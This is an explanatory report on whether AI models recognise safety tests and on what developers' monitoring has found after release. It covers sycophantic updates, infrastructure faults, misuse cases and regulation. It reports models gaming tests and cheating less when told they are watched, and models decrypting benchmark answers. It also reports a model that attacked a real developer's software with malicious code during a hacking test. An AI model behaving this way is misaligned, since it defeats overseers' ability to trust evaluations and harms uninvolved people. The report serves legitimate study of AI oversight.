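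But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In the same study, researchers searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They found such statements in 26.8% of samples from a set of 15 tests for scheming (covert misbehaviour in pursuit of a goal) and in 0.018% of samples from real use. Almost all the statements in the scheming tests came from a single test about sabotage. In eight of the 15 tests, the model never mentioned the possibility, though it could identify nearly every transcript as a test when asked.

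More recent models may consider the possibility that they are being tested far more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. This makes good behaviour in that test weaker evidence about behaviour in use, because AISI had few cases in which the model showed no such suspicion. The figure doesn't show that the suspicion made the model behave better, or how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If it were equally common there, it could explain little of any difference in behaviour between the test and real use.

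Some Chinese models can also detect safety tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals within a few months.

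### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's test result can change if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and an answer obtained by decryption is not evidence of that skill.

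Safety tests are harder to interpret, because a model's awareness that it is being tested can push the results in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. If recognising a test had simply made the models behave better, they should have done better in the tests than in real use.

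A model's guess about what the test measures may explain the gap. In OpenAI's tests, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the test's purpose improved performance if that purpose was correct and reduced it if wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For instance, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might try harder to get past a barrier. Other companies' tests may not err in the same direction as OpenAI's.

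*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an independent experiment on Anthropic's models that gave a different result. The experiment gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and some runs included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7% but hardly changed that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

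The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task and one wording, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. But the contrast between two versions of the same model suggests that a developer can't assume a newer version will be indifferent to being tested because an older one was. Fable 5.2 also cheated on another task that was not an obvious trap, as one would expect if it had learned to avoid recognisable traps rather than cheating in general.

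Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. Another model then judges whether awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. It did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust a low rate of misbehaviour in the audit.

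The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software of a real developer unconnected with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated, but that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Improvement due to training should carry over to real use, but much of any improvement due to awareness of the test might not.

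In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A model that wrongly decides a real person is simulated can do as much damage as one that knows the person is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the incident in simulations, where Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

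## What monitoring has found after AI models were released

Developers can keep monitoring people's requests and a model's replies after they release it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of faults they found only this way.

### How developers watch a model in use

A popular chatbot has too many conversations for any company's staff to read them all, so monitoring for misuse usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores each conversation for signs of a particular problem, such as planned violence. Staff then review some of the highest-scoring conversations.

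Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will flag about 101,000 conversations, of which fewer than 1% are true cases. A slower second check might keep 90% of those true cases and clear 99% of the false alarms. Staff would then have about 1,800 conversations to read each day, 45% of them true cases.

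A classifier finds only the kinds of problem its developer had in mind. The developer can look for others by reading a random sample of conversations, but a sample seldom contains a rare failure. If staff at the same service read 10,000 random conversations a day, they will take 100 days on average to find a failure that happens once in a million conversations, and by then it will have happened about 10,000 times.

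Users also report problems, to the developer or in public. They can notice faults that nobody thought to look for, but people misled by a chatbot may not realize it, and people who use a model for fraud have no reason to report it. Developers therefore also investigate suspicious accounts, combining evidence from many conversations to identify who runs them. Outside the companies, incident databases collect reports of harm from many AI systems.

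The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six categories. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Category | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A coding assistant becomes forgetful after an update |
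| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Faulty servers garble some replies |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and of high quality for users? | A chatbot flatters people |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Criminals use a stolen account |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | A company fails to keep records that the law requires |
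| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Many people come to depend on a chatbot for company |

Practitioners have no agreed standards for monitoring released models. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop participant said. The information is also scattered. A developer may not know how people use a product that another company has built on its model, and that company usually can't examine the model's internal workings. Incident databases use different criteria, and another participant complained that they depend heavily on what journalists happen to cover.

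Rao and colleagues also describe human reviewers who can't keep up with growing use, and new features that arrive before anyone has worked out how to monitor them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists methods for detecting deceptive behaviour as underexplored. It leaves open how often to monitor and whether riskier systems need more monitoring. A company that says it monitors its model therefore tells readers little unless it also explains what it looks for and how often.

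### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update with fixed sets of questions that measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and with safety tests that checked its answers to dangerous requests. Experts had also spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, the company gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

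Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the update. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

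A larger A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it believes this contributed to the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so flattery could improve the model's results.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

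### Faults in the system around the model

A developer can also make a model worse without retraining it. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models caused this, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

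Anthropic's tests did not detect the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*. A test that checks only the final answer could miss such mistakes. Engineers then had trouble finding the cause because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict their access to conversations that users have not reported.

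In the spring of 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes whose overlapping effects looked like one general decline.

The first was Anthropic's decision to reduce how long the model reasons by default, because long delays could make the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, results had been only slightly worse, but users preferred the better answers, so it reversed the change.

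The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude no longer had its earlier reasons for what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

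The third was an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline. After the complaints, wider testing showed a 3% drop in scores on one test, and the company removed the instruction at once.

The table shows how long these Claude Code problems and two of the 2025 faults lasted. The dates for the 2025 faults come from a company notice that Willison quotes in *Anthropic status* (2025).

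| Problem | Started | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse replies from Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Worse replies from Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

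Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the Claude Code problems. It had started investigating in early March, but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to introduce risky changes gradually, much as a lender starts a new customer on a small credit limit.

A fault that comes from training can take longer to remove. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which also introduced calculator hacking, in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that staff noticed the increase while looking into complaints that the model was overfamiliar, but did not find it especially alarming. They investigated again when the word became even more common with GPT-5.4.

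Monitoring showed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which made goblins about 78 times as frequent per reply as in ChatGPT's other replies. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures when training this personality, and that the habit had spread to the model's other replies. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and developed the same habit. This habit was harmless, but a dangerous one could pass from one model to the next in the same way.

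### Misuse by customers

When a customer misuses a model, the developer can close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and data theft. In one, criminals stole API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer.

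Three weeks is a long time compared with the speed of the attacks. The same criminals stole data in bulk from one software company within hours of first gaining access. Even if Anthropic had closed the account the next day, that company would still have lost its data, although later victims might have escaped.

The misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have prevented other misuse, or Anthropic may have failed to detect it.

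Detecting a dangerous user also does little good if the developer misjudges the danger. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's usage policy. Reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, most of them at a school. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

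O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company's system for catching banned users who return had missed a second account belonging to the killer. OpenAI found that account only after the killer's name became public. O'Leary writes that the company has since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible and would now report the original account.

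Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. A lower threshold would also require the police to investigate people who had only written something alarming in what they thought was a private conversation. Mass killings are so rare that nearly everyone reported would never have committed one.

### Why these cases can't give a miss rate

Companies publish cases like these because something went wrong or the case is unusual. Anthropic describes the operations in its misuse report as its most notable cases, not typical ones. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking, including only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

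The cases therefore can't show what share of faults tests miss. Suppose a company's tests stop 95 faults before release and users find another five. The public will read about five failures, just as it would if the tests had stopped only five faults. In both cases, there may be other faults that nobody has found. To calculate a miss rate, researchers would need a record of the faults each developer caught before release and an independent search for those that both tests and monitoring missed.

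### Privacy and other limits on monitoring

The more closely a developer examines conversations, the less privacy its users have. Some methods try to avoid this by reporting only totals. In one system, Anthropic has Claude answer set questions about a sample of conversations, groups similar answers, and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. This protects individuals, but it can hide a failure that affects only a few people.

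Rao and colleagues add that privacy law and promises to business customers can stop companies from sharing activity logs with outside investigators. As a result, the developer is often the only organisation that can check whether its own monitoring works.

Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute has found.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI and Anthropic could make all the corrections described so far because they ran the models on computers they controlled. But when a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer can't see the conversations on those machines or close anyone's account. Marketing AI Institute points out that OpenAI could not have rolled back the GPT-4o update if the model had been open.

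The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone use it. People can also retrain their own copies to remove the model's refusals. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers, but someone who wants to avoid monitoring can run the model privately.

One advantage of publishing a model's weights is that outside researchers can study it without the developer's permission and may find faults that the developer's staff missed. They can warn the public about these faults, but neither they nor the developer can recall the copies.

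For an open-weight model, tests before publication are therefore the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. The developer could first offer the model only through its own service for several months, then publish the weights if no serious problem emerged. That would provide better evidence about ordinary use than tests alone, but not about what people will do with the model after retraining it.

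### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems, including those that employers use to select applicants and lenders use to assess creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, its provider must manage the risks and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, the provider must systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*. Monitoring is meant to let providers correct problems quickly, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* describes it as especially important for systems that continue to learn in use.

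The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Those for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

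One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard. The European Commission must also produce guidance and a template for companies' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, according to the text of the amended law on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies may therefore see the template only three months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

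A separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models, covers the models behind ChatGPT and Claude and has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents.

Three American states, including California and New York, have passed laws aimed at large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026), it also requires safety frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but they must report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

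Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer does the monitoring it has promised, which the public can't tell from a published framework.

None of these state laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release. They require developers to report severe events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report a flattering chatbot or a forgetful coding agent, so official incident reports will not include everything that tests miss.

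### Tests first, monitoring first, or both

Some policymakers want tests to decide whether a model may be released. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The main argument for such tests is that some harm is too large or too fast to correct afterwards. For example, a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot within a day, but withdrawing a model would not recover any instructions for a biological weapon that it had already given out.

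Critics can reply that a required test may give false reassurance. GPT-4o passed the tests OpenAI chose, and a government might not have chosen better ones. Testing also delays useful products, and a model that passes may still become dangerous when another company gives it new tools.

Others put more weight on preparing society to cope with failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means reducing damage whatever its source, for instance by repairing software flaws faster so that an attacker with a capable model finds fewer targets. Unlike developer monitoring, this also protects people against open-weight models and companies that ignore the rules.

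Defenders need time to build resilience, and they have to build it before attackers act. A small hospital may need months to replace old software. If a developer releases a model before the hospital is ready, the hospital's patients bear a risk that the developer chose to take.

Rao and colleagues consider tests before release valuable, but argue that developers must also keep measuring a system in real use, because its behaviour varies and testers can't anticipate every situation. Developers can then use what they learn from monitoring to improve the next round of tests, as they did for sycophancy.

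A company that tests models before release and monitors them afterward must still decide how to divide its money and staff between the two. The NIST workshops found that monitoring competes with commercial pressure and requires experts who are hard to hire. If a law requires a test before release, the company has a deadline it can't ignore. But it can gradually cut back on monitoring without anyone outside noticing, unless an auditor checks.
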